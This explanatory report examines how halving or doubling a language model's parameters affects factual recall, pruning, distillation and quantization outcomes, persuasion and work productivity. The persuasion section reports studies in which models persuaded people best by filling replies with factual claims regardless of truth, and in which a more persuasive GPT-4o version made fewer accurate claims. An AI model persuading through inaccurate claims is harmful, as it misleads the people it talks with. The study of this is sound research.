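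Models of many widths and depths stored close to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly four million of these people, and a model half that size can store about two million. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters would be enough to store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

Real models of that size recall far less. The same experiments suggest that this is because the parameter count only sets a ceiling, and how close a model gets to it depends heavily on the training text. Reaching 2 bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, often in different words. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Starting each useful passage with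 a special marker, similar to a website's name, reduced that loss to a factor of two.

In 2025, Morris and colleagues estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), they separated what a model memorizes about its particular training data from what it learns about text in general. Their measure is broader than counting names and their attributes, and Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is a lower bound, which probably explains part of the difference. If capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, halving the parameters halves the capacity under either estimate.

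### A test of obscure facts

Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested recall in finished models with 1,400 questions divided into seven tiers of obscurity. Li set the tiers with six reference models, ordered mostly by size. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion doesn't. None of the reference models could answer the questions in tier 7.

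In the current version of the paper, Li fits a straight line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(N)

The score is a percentage, and N is the total number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points, so a doubling adds 4.8. The first version of the paper, which used 89 models and a different scoring rule, implied 4.4 points per doubling. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91).

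Li also fitted a line to each tier. Converting those slopes to doublings shows which facts a larger model is most likely to gain.

| Tier | Example | Average gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | 2.2 points |
| 2 | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 4.3 points |
| 3 | The year of the Battle of Hastings | 8.3 points |
| 4 | The year Lawrence Heritage State Park was founded | 8.9 points |
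| 5 | The year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded | 6.7 points |
| 6 | The year the Museu da Misericórdia was founded | 2.3 points |
| 7 | The country where Tadekho Hill is | 0.7 points |

These are averages over models of very different sizes. For a model with a few hundred million parameters, most of the gain would come from the first two tiers, which larger models have already mastered.

Storage grows in proportion to size, but each doubling adds the same number of points because obscure facts far outnumber famous ones and the test takes 200 questions from each tier. A model must therefore store many times more facts to move up a tier. For the same reason, the 4.8-point gain is partly a property of this test. Doubling a large model would change almost nothing on a quiz about capital cities, for example.

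Models also recall a fact better when the training text mentions it more often, as the theory that skills are learned in order of frequency would predict. For 78 of the questions, Li compared recall with the number of views of the relevant English Wikipedia page and found a correlation of 0.77. But the fact itself has to be common, not just its subject. Models did worse on the founding years of towns than the towns' prominence would suggest, probably because most pages that mention a town don't say when it was founded.

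Li's method of choosing questions makes the link with size look somewhat stronger than it is. He dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a stronger reference model got them wrong and a weaker one got them right. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also favours questions on which larger models do better. The link is still strong on SimpleQA, a factual test from OpenAI that did not go through this selection (R² = 0.90), although only ten models had published scores.

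### What the audit changed

The first version of the paper became known mainly for using the line in reverse, to estimate closed models' sizes from their scores. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reran the analysis and found two problems that greatly affected this estimate.

One was the scoring. A wrong answer lost a point, so a small model that guessed a lot could score below zero on the hard tiers. According to the paper, these scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This lifted the average score from about −39% to 5% for models with fewer than a billion parameters, but only from 51% to 57% for models above 500 billion. The line became flatter, so each extra point represented about 17% more parameters instead of 8.5%. This difference compounds with each point,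 so it has a large effect on the estimated size of a closed model that scores well above most of the open ones.

Some of the questions were also faulty. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400, mostly because a name could refer to several people or places. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, though there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica.

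Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Li then revised the paper, dropping the penalty for wrong answers and removing 89 questions that his own checks had flagged, and arrived at a third estimate.

| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Wrong answers | Parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | −1, tiers raised to zero if negative | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
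| Benjamin and Lawrence | −1, tiers may be negative | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 0 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

None of these estimates is reliable. Benjamin and Lawrence presented 1.5 trillion as evidence that the method is sensitive to arbitrary choices, and said they were quite uncertain about the true figure. In a reply to their post, Li tried several combinations of scoring rules and reference models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and said that AI agents had generated the paper, code and dataset in about four days.

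The intervals in the table show only the scatter of models around one line and leave out the uncertainty about which line to use. The revised fit also has very few models above a trillion parameters and none above 1.6 trillion. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, both with more than two trillion, could now help extend it.

The relationship between size and recall was much more robust. Benjamin and Lawrence found that, in every reasonable subset of the open models, recall rose by around 15 points with each tenfold increase in size. They also confirmed that recall at a given size had not improved over time, and that total parameters predict recall better than active parameters do.

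### Total and active parameters

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's revised fit, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in recall and active parameters for 41%, down from 79% and 51% in the first version. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a narrow range in which to find a trend. When they compared how closely each measure could recover a model's known size, the active count was only about 13% worse. Still, they found that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters recalls about as much as a dense model of that size, and far more than a dense model with 37 billion.

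Two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family offer a more direct comparison. One is a dense model with 27 billion parameters. The other is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active for each token. The mixture-of-experts model uses about a ninth as many parameters per token, but it scores 54.8% in Li's results, compared with 51.8% for the dense model.

Allen-Zhu and Li found much the same under controlled conditions. Models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters for each token, but dense models with the same total number of parameters could store only 1.3 times as much. By Li's line, a 1.3-fold reduction in size would lower the score by less than two points. In his data, however, the mixture-of-experts models score two to four points higher than dense models of the same total size, perhaps because many of them are newer and were trained on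 more text.

Mixture-of-experts models often do worse overall than dense models with the same total parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a lack of storage is probably not the reason. This suggests that the models are weaker in other abilities, though the experiment didn't test which ones. If so, training such a model with half as many experts would mainly reduce how many facts it can store, while having the router pick half as many experts for each token would leave most of its storage intact.

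### Two sizes from the same developer

The next table uses Li's results to compare models within two families. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have about 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the Qwen3.5 models have 35, 122 and 397 billion. All five reasoned before answering.

| Tier | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.5, 35B | Qwen3.5, 122B | Qwen3.5, 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
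| 2 | 95% | 98% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 64% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 92% |
| 4 | 26% | 63% | 55% | 80% | 82% |
| 5 | 7% | 31% | 21% | 39% | 49% |
| 6 | 6% | 12% | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 7 | 6% | 9% | 15% | 8% | 15% |
| Average | 43.5% | 56.4% | 54.8% | 61.3% | 64.7% |

The two gpt-oss models are nearly equal on common facts, but on tier 4 the larger one recalls more than twice as much. A user who asked both about well-known events might not notice a difference. Differences of two or three points in a single tier could be chance, since each tier has at most 200 questions.

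The gain from each doubling varies a lot from family to family.

| Family | Parameters | Total gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12 to 27 billion | 6.5 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen3 | 8 to 14 billion | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Qwen3 | 14 to 32 billion | 3.0 points | 2.5 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 to 27 billion | 7.7 points | 4.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 35 to 122 billion | 6.5 points | 3.6 points |
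| Qwen3.5 | 122 to 397 billion | 3.4 points | 2.0 points |
| gpt-oss | 20 to 120 billion | 12.9 points | 5.0 points |
| Nemotron 3 | 30 to 120 billion | 15.7 points | 7.9 points |
| Nemotron 3 | 120 to 550 billion | 9.2 points | 4.2 points |

The average of 4.8 points is therefore a rough guide to any particular pair. Sometimes the larger model does worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4 Flash, but it scores 60.1% to Flash's 74.8% when both answer directly. When both reason first, Pro leads 77.3% to 73.0%. Li treats the direct version of Pro as an outlier that performs far below what its size would predict.

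These comparisons don't isolate size completely. A developer may give the smaller model different training text, or train it on a larger model's answers (distillation). Either choice can narrow or widen the gap. Differences between developers are also large. The Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters scores nearly as high as gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three times as many.

### Where better training can replace size

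Li collected the scores developers had published for their open models to find out whether scores on other tests follow size as closely. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro mix knowledge with reasoning, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. The last column shows how much scores changed each month for models of the same size.

| Test | Number of models | R² with total parameters | Change per month at a fixed size |
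|---|---|---|---|
| Li's recall test | 93 | 0.91 | +0.1 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.0 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | +0.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | +0.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | +2.0 points |

A model can be expected to score about 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond than a model of the same size released a year earlier, but only about one point higher on the recall test, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. The proposed "densing law", which describes how quickly small models catch up with older, larger ones, evidently doesn't apply to obscure facts.

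A low R² across developers and release dates means that factors other than size also affect reasoning, but size can still be important. Among Meta's first Llama models, for example, those with twice the parameters scored clearly higher on MMLU. The monthly gains could also partly reflect training aimed at these particular tests.

DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, R1, both have 671 billion parameters. R1 could keep a running total for far more steps than V3, but the two were nearly equal on Li's recall test, where R1 scored 70.3% and V3 scored 68.8%. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, reasoning improved recall by an average of 2.3 points, and the gain disappeared on the most obscure tier. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact only if the model has stored it.

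Distillation seems to have a similar limit. DeepSeek trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on answers from R1, which is nearly ten times larger. The trained model scores 57.2% on the recall test, almost the same as Meta's own Llama 3.3, which has the same size and scores 56.8%.

### Which subjects gain most

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied whether some subjects benefit more from scale than others. They trained 255 models with budgets of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs on three collections of text. They then compared the loss on each group of MMLU subjects with the loss on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). If both losses follow power laws in compute C, so does their ratio:

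loss on subject / loss on STEM = γ × C^Δβ

The constant γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If Δβ is negative, the subject is catching up with STEM.

The gap in loss between the humanities and STEM narrowed on all three collections as compute grew. On one of them, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss from 2.45 to 1.56 on STEM and from 3.16 to about 1.61 on the humanities, an average of about 7% and 10% per doubling. On another, made up of filtered web pages, only part of the gap had closed by the end.

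The humanities questions include law and philosophy, which require argument, and many STEM questions test facts, so this result doesn't show that recall gained more than reasoning. The models were also small, and because their compute went into both parameters and training text, we can't infer what doubling the parameters alone would do.

Increasing scale doesn't close every gap in performance between varieties of English. Held and colleagues also compared the loss on written English from different countries with the loss on American English. As compute grew, the gap narrowed for Canada, stayed about the same for Singapore, and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. Loss improved faster on varieties with more English-speaking internet users, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties. Larger models had a lower loss on all of them, but the benefit was greatest for the varieties that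 probably had the most examples in the training text.

### Knowing more and guessing less

A model that hasn't learned a fact can decline to answer or guess. A score that counts only correct answers treats these the same unless the guess is right. Suppose two models have each learned half the answers to a test. The first declines to answer the rest and scores 50%. The second guesses, gets another 5% right, and scores 55%, but 45% of its answers are false. If each wrong answer subtracts a point, the first still scores 50% and the second scores 10%.

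How often a model guesses depends mostly on its later training. In Li's results for tiers 5 to 7, GPT-4.1 recalled about half of the facts and gave false answers to nearly all the other questions, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. OpenAI's later GPT-5 mini recalled only about an eighth of the facts, but it gave false answers to just 3% to 4% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 3% of all questions.

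Declining to answer can also make a model look smaller than it is. On tier 5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions and got 77% right. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85% and got 15% right. Li considers it plausible that Sonnet 4 still had most of this knowledge, but its refusals don't show what it would have answered.

Doubling the size of a model that always answers would turn about five in every 100 of its answers on Li's test from false to true. Training the original model to decline questions it is likely to get wrong could prevent many more false answers without adding parameters, but the model would also decline some questions it would have answered correctly.

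## What happens when an existing model is cut down?

NVIDIA has cut trained models to about half their size with a loss of only a few points on most tests, but had to retrain them on roughly a hundred billion tokens. With little retraining, scores on some tests stay level until a fifth to a half of the layers are removed and then collapse, while mathematics scores fall from the first cut. The point of collapse varies so much between models that developers have to find it by testing.

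### Pruning, distillation and quantization

A 70-billion-parameter model that stores each parameter in 16 bits (two bytes) takes up 140 gigabytes of memory. Developers have three main ways to make it smaller, and they often combine them.

- **Pruning** removes parts of the finished model. Depth pruning takes out whole layers. Width pruning keeps the layers but makes them narrower. Removing half of the parameters reduces the memory to 70 gigabytes.
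- **Distillation** trains a smaller model, the student, to match the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, such as 90% for "Paris" and 4% for "Lyon", so the student learns more from each token of text than it would in ordinary training.
- **Quantization** keeps every parameter but stores it in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 also reduces the memory to 70 gigabytes.

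### Removing layers

A model can often do without some of its layers because each layer only adds a correction to the numbers it receives:

output = input + correction

If a layer makes only a small correction to its input, removing that layer barely changes what the next one receives. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, therefore deleted the block of layers whose output was most similar to its input, then briefly retrained the model on at most 328 million tokens of web text. They did this to seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters.

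Scores on MMLU barely changed at first, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing.

| Model or family | Share of layers removed when MMLU collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen | 20% |

After the brief retraining, the loss rose slowly and steadily as the researchers removed more layers, even at the points where MMLU scores collapsed, so it did not predict the collapse. Unlike MMLU scores, Llama 2 70B's scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed any layers.

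Gromov and colleagues suggested that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. They also considered whether pruned models simply struggle to write long answers, but MMLU scores held up about as well when the model had to write out its reasoning first. The suggestion about deeper layers is still tentative, since HellaSwag doesn't require much reasoning in the usual sense.

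Newer small models seem to lose quality after less pruning. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) compared ten models and found that the quality of OPT-30B and LLaMA-13B, both from the early 2020s, stayed nearly level until 50–60% pruning, while LLaMA-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini started to decline sooner. One likely reason is that developers now train small models on far more text per parameter, which leaves fewer parameters idle. But the two newer models are also much smaller than OPT-30B, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

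Pruned models remain weakest at mathematics and programming. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then used a single graphics processor to retrain each one on answers written by its unpruned version. Llama 3.1 8B kept nearly 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tests where it had to write an answer.

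Retraining the pruned models on the kind of problem they were tested on restored only part of their lost accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B solved 89.4% of GSM8K problems before pruning and 2.1% after. Retraining on GSM8K's own practice problems brought it back to 65.2%. Llama fell from 79.3% to 0.9% and recovered to 51.5%. Mistral started at 46.1% and recovered to only 11.3%.

Pruning damaged some very basic skills. One pruned model set up a word problem correctly, then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Shrestha and colleagues therefore tested sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the answer is a single digit and errors can't come from losing track of a long solution. Average accuracy fell to 29% across three model families, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. Llama reached about 50% after retraining, down from 60% before pruning. Pruned models also left brackets unclosed when writing code.

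Removing even one layer could sharply lower scores on mathematics and code, but summarization was much less sensitive. The critical layer differed from model to model, so a layer that can be safely removed from one model may be critical in another.

Pruning poses a further problem for models that reason at length, which may write thousands of tokens before answering. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) reports that standard pruning made such models less accurate and slower on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Slower answers defeat much of the purpose of pruning. The paper's method uses the model's reasoning text to guide the pruning. With half of the parameters set to zero and no retraining, it preserved up to 95% of the original accuracy on mathematics and code. That is the best case, but it shows that the damage depends on how engineers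 choose which parameters to remove as well as on how many they remove.

### Halving a model and retraining it

Minitron is the closest thing to a clean halving. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues made it from NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B (*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, 2024). They ran 1,024 samples of text through the model, ranked its parts by how strongly they responded, and removed the weakest. This cut the model from 15.6 billion parameters to 8.3 billion, or from 12.5 billion to 6.2 billion without the embeddings. They then distilled the original model into the pruned one, using 94 billion tokens.

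The table also includes Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier NVIDIA model that started from random parameters.

| | Original, 15.6B | Pruned and retrained, 8.3B | From scratch, 8.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 8 trillion | 94 billion more | 3.8 trillion |
| MMLU | 66.6% | 63.8% | 54.7% |
| HellaSwag | 84.6% | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| Winogrande | 83.6% | 79.0% | 75.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 58.8% | 52.6% | 52.8% |
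| GSM8K | 48.5% | 51.3% | 24.0% |
| HumanEval | 35.4% | 31.6% | 20.7% |

Retraining the pruned model, including running the teacher, took about 4% of the compute used to train Nemotron-3 8B, yet the pruned model did better on five of the six tests. Some of its advantage probably comes from newer training text, which may also explain why it scored higher than the original model on GSM8K.

A second experiment controlled for this by making 4-billion-parameter models with roughly equal compute. The distilled models were trained on fewer tokens because running the teacher also uses compute.

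| Method | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 150 billion | 46.2% | 24.4% |
| Pruned from 15B, ordinary training | 150 billion | 50.9% | 24.6% |
| Pruned from 15B, distillation | 100 billion | 51.0% | 37.8% |
| Pruned from 15B to 8B to 4B, distillation | 100 billion | 52.0% | 42.5% |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so pruning followed by ordinary training left the model with no measurable ability on that test. Distillation restored some of that ability, and pruning in two stages restored more. The budgets exclude the training of the original 15-billion-parameter model.

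How engineers cut a model can matter more than how many parameters they remove. After a short retraining on 1.8 billion tokens, a width-pruned model with 7.7 billion parameters had a loss of 2.049, lower than the 2.155 of a depth-pruned model with 9.4 billion. That gap is nearly five times the 0.022-nat increase that the Chinchilla formula gives for halving a 70-billion-parameter model, though the models and text are different.

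The damage immediately after a cut is also a poor predictor of the damage that remains after retraining. A model cut in both depth and width started with a lower loss than one cut only in width, but after about 0.8 billion tokens of retraining, the width-only model had the lower loss.

Shrestha and colleagues examined a different Minitron model, which NVIDIA had made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and retraining the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After they trained it further, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original model's score, and still had trouble with single-digit sums. NVIDIA had reported better results after more rounds of training on mathematics and code, so enough text of that kind may repair the damage.

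More recent projects have used more retraining. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes producing the base version of a pruned model by removing layers, distilling on about 120 billion tokens, narrowing the remaining layers, and then distilling on another 360 billion tokens.

The newest example combines all three methods in a mixture-of-experts model. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA cut a model from 120 billion total and 12 billion active parameters to 74 billion and 9 billion. The original had 512 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and used 22 for each token. The smaller model has between 240 and 496, depending on the layer, and uses nine. Distillation took 120 billion tokens and about 64 hours on 128 processors. The average score on nine tests fell from 57.6 to 54.7.

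NVIDIA then trained the smaller model further and stored its experts in about 2 bits per parameter, which reduced the file from 148 to 22 gigabytes. It used distillation again to recover some of the lost quality.

| Test | Original, 120B | Pruned, 74B, 16-bit | Pruned, 74B, mostly 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.8 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 71.5 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
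| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 61.9 | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 51.2 | 55.6 | 52.2 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 47.3 | 44.5 | 41.0 |
| GDPVal-AA v2 (professional tasks) | 34.5 | 31.1 | 28.5 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 26.0 | 21.8 | 16.9 |

Factual recall suffered most in relative terms. The final model scored 35% lower than the original on AA-Omniscience but only 5% lower on GPQA Diamond. This fits the evidence that facts take up storage, which both pruning and quantization reduce. The final model scored higher than the original on MCP-Atlas because NVIDIA trained the pruned model on simulated tasks of the same kind, which added about 8 points. The table therefore shows the combined effect of the cuts and the later training, and the cuts alone would have lowered scores more.

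### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out a formula for the loss of a student that starts from scratch. They used students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. The formula is

L_S = L_T + G × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

where L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used for distillation. The last bracket resembles the Chinchilla formula and shrinks as the student grows or sees more text. The factor G describes how hard the teacher is to copy:

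G = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d × L_alone))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Here L_alone is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data.

A better teacher has a lower L_T, which lowers the first term of the student's loss but raises G. The student benefits overall at first, but eventually the teacher's predictions become so hard to copy that improving the teacher further makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The formula doesn't include the teacher's size, so a small teacher with a lot of training and a large one with less are equally useful if they have the same loss.

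The formula predicted loss to within about 1%, including for students stronger than those used to fit it. That is accurate enough for choosing a teacher or a token budget. But at a loss of 2 nats, a 1% error is 0.02 nats, about the effect of halving Chinchilla's parameters, so the formula could miss a difference of that size.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough text, ordinary training does equally well. Running a teacher twice the student's size takes about four operations per student parameter for each token, on top of the six for training the student, which raises the computation per token by two-thirds.

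### A scaling law for quantization

For quantization after training, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that the added loss follows

added loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/g)

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters and P is the number of bits per parameter after quantization. C, a, b and g are fitted constants. Because P is in the exponent, every bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor. If one bit fewer tripled it, going from 8 bits to 4 would multiply it by 81.

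The exponents a and b are similar, so the damage depends mostly on how many tokens the model was trained on per parameter. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into each parameter, which makes rounding more harmful. A half-sized model trained on the same text has twice as many tokens per parameter, so by this formula it would also lose more from quantization. In the most heavily trained small models, additional training text raised the loss after quantization.

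A model can adapt if training itself uses low precision. For this case, the researchers replace N in the Chinchilla formula with an effective parameter count:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/h))

With a made-up value of 2.5 for the constant h, a 10-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits would have the same loss as an unquantized 8-billion-parameter model. At 2 bits, it would match a 5.5-billion-parameter one. The effect of quantizing a model can therefore be compared directly with the effect of halving its parameter count.

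Kumar and colleagues based the formulas on 465 training runs, mostly with models of 30 to 220 million parameters, and checked them on models of up to 1.7 billion. They measured only loss, so the formulas don't show which abilities would get worse.

Later work casts doubt on the role of training text. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantized hundreds of saved versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, the damage from quantization stayed fairly constant for trillions of tokens and rose sharply only when the developers lowered the learning rate near the end of training.

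To separate the two causes, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained their own 160-million-parameter models on 10 to 100 billion tokens. When they held the learning rate constant and then lowered it over a short period, the damage was about the same for every amount of text. When they used the schedule from the 2024 study, the damage grew with the amount of text, as Kumar and colleagues had found. The longest of these runs used about 600 tokens per parameter, well into the range where the 2024 formula predicts greater damage.

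Heavily trained models can get much worse when quantized, but the amount of training text doesn't seem to be the main reason. Developers can reduce the damage through how they train: higher learning rates made models easier to quantize at a similar loss, and so did averaging the parameters of several saved versions. A forecast based only on the number of parameters, training tokens and bits leaves out these choices.

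Quantizing a large model can also be better than using a smaller one at full precision. In NVIDIA's tests, the mostly 2-bit version of Bolt beat the 16-bit version of Qwen3.6 35B-A3B on 11 of 14 measures, although the Qwen model would take up about three times as much memory. Qwen did better on factual recall, scoring 19.5 to Bolt's 16.9. The two models come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effects of precision and parameter count.

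### Cutting a model in half or training one at half the size

Meta's original Llama models with 13 and 6.7 billion parameters were trained on the same number of tokens and are close in size to the two versions of Nemotron-4. Comparing the two pairs gives a rough idea of how training a model at half the size differs from cutting one in half.

| Test | Llama, trained at half the size | Nemotron-4, pruned and retrained |
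|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −11.9 points | −2.8 points |
| ARC-Challenge | −5.2 points | −6.2 points |
| Winogrande | −4.8 points | −4.6 points |
| HellaSwag | −3.1 points | −3.9 points |
| HumanEval | −3.1 points | −3.8 points |

On four of the five tests, the losses are within about a point of each other. MMLU is the exception, perhaps because the smaller Llama scored not far above guessing and the pruned Nemotron had a much stronger teacher. Cutting a model in half and retraining it thoroughly therefore does about as much harm as training one at half the size, but cutting it with little or no retraining can do far more.

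The loss of a model trained from scratch at half the size is easier to predict than the loss of one pruned to that size, because scaling laws cover training from scratch. Pruning adds several choices that those laws leave out, including which parts to remove and what text to use for retraining.

Testing a cut takes much less compute, however. Muralidharan and colleagues compared 15 possible shapes for their 8-billion-parameter model by briefly retraining each one. The ranking changed a lot at first but settled after about 1.4 billion tokens, while the final retraining used 94 billion. Basic quantization needs no retraining, so a developer can quantize the model and run the tests.

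Before training a model, a developer has to rely on a formula to predict whether it will keep its output quality when its weights are stored in 4 bits each. The learning-rate schedule alone could make that forecast wrong.

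## How much of the difference do users notice?

In an experiment with nearly 26,000 people, doubling a language model's parameters made its political messages about 0.9 percentage points more persuasive. In two experiments on professional work, doubling the training compute saved people roughly 2% to 4% of their time. A single user would hardly notice effects this small. They might easily notice when only the larger model knows an obscure fact, but most requests don't depend on obscure facts.

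### Persuading people with one message

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 adults in the United States. Twenty-two of the models were open, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are not public. The researchers gave every open model the same further training on 10,000 instructions and answers, so that differences in such training would not distort the comparison.

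Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Participants read one message or none, then said how much they agreed with the position. A model of average size, 37.9 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 0.9 points per doubling and 2.9 points per tenfold increase. The 95% confidence interval for a doubling is about 0.4 to 1.3 points.

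The gain is probably smaller for large models. Small models sometimes wrote incoherent text, strayed from the topic or argued for the wrong side. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for these failures, size no longer had a statistically significant effect on persuasiveness. The two commercial models never failed in these ways, so more parameters could not improve them in this respect. Neither was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

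The forecast for much larger models depends on the choice of curve. An S-shaped curve fitted the data slightly better than a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The S-shaped curve predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. A power law fitted nearly as well but allows a gain of up to about 5 points.

### Persuading people in conversation

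*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a second experiment, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked with one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. This time the researchers measured scale by training compute, which varied by a factor of more than 10,000.

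Across all models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.6 points of persuasion. Among the open models, which all had the same further training, it added 1.8 points. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, the estimate was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Any effect of scale there was too small to separate from the effects of the companies' different methods.

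Post-training made a larger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, and the researchers assumed both used the same pre-training compute. By their fitted line, a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.2 points.

They also tried choosing the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, using a second model trained to predict which reply would persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9. The fitted line for open models predicts a similar gain, 3.1 points, from moving to the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which has about 50 times as many parameters and was trained on the same amount of text.

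In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that fine-tuning can make very small models as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. But the small model needed help from a version of GPT-4o, which chose its replies. Training the Llama models directly on persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

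People's reactions were also a poor guide to accuracy. Models persuaded best when they filled their replies with factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

### Time and quality at work

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators short texts to translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Some worked alone, and the rest used one of 13 models. A tenfold increase in the model's training compute reduced the time per task by 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.18 standard deviations. At that rate, a doubling would reduce the time by about 4%, or 16 seconds on a seven-minute task, and raise the grade by less than a tenth of a point.

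The benefit depended heavily on the user. Translators who had been slow on a test task without AI saved 21.1% per tenfold increase, while the faster ones saved 4.9%. A skilled translator might therefore notice almost no difference between two models where a less skilled one would notice a clear difference.

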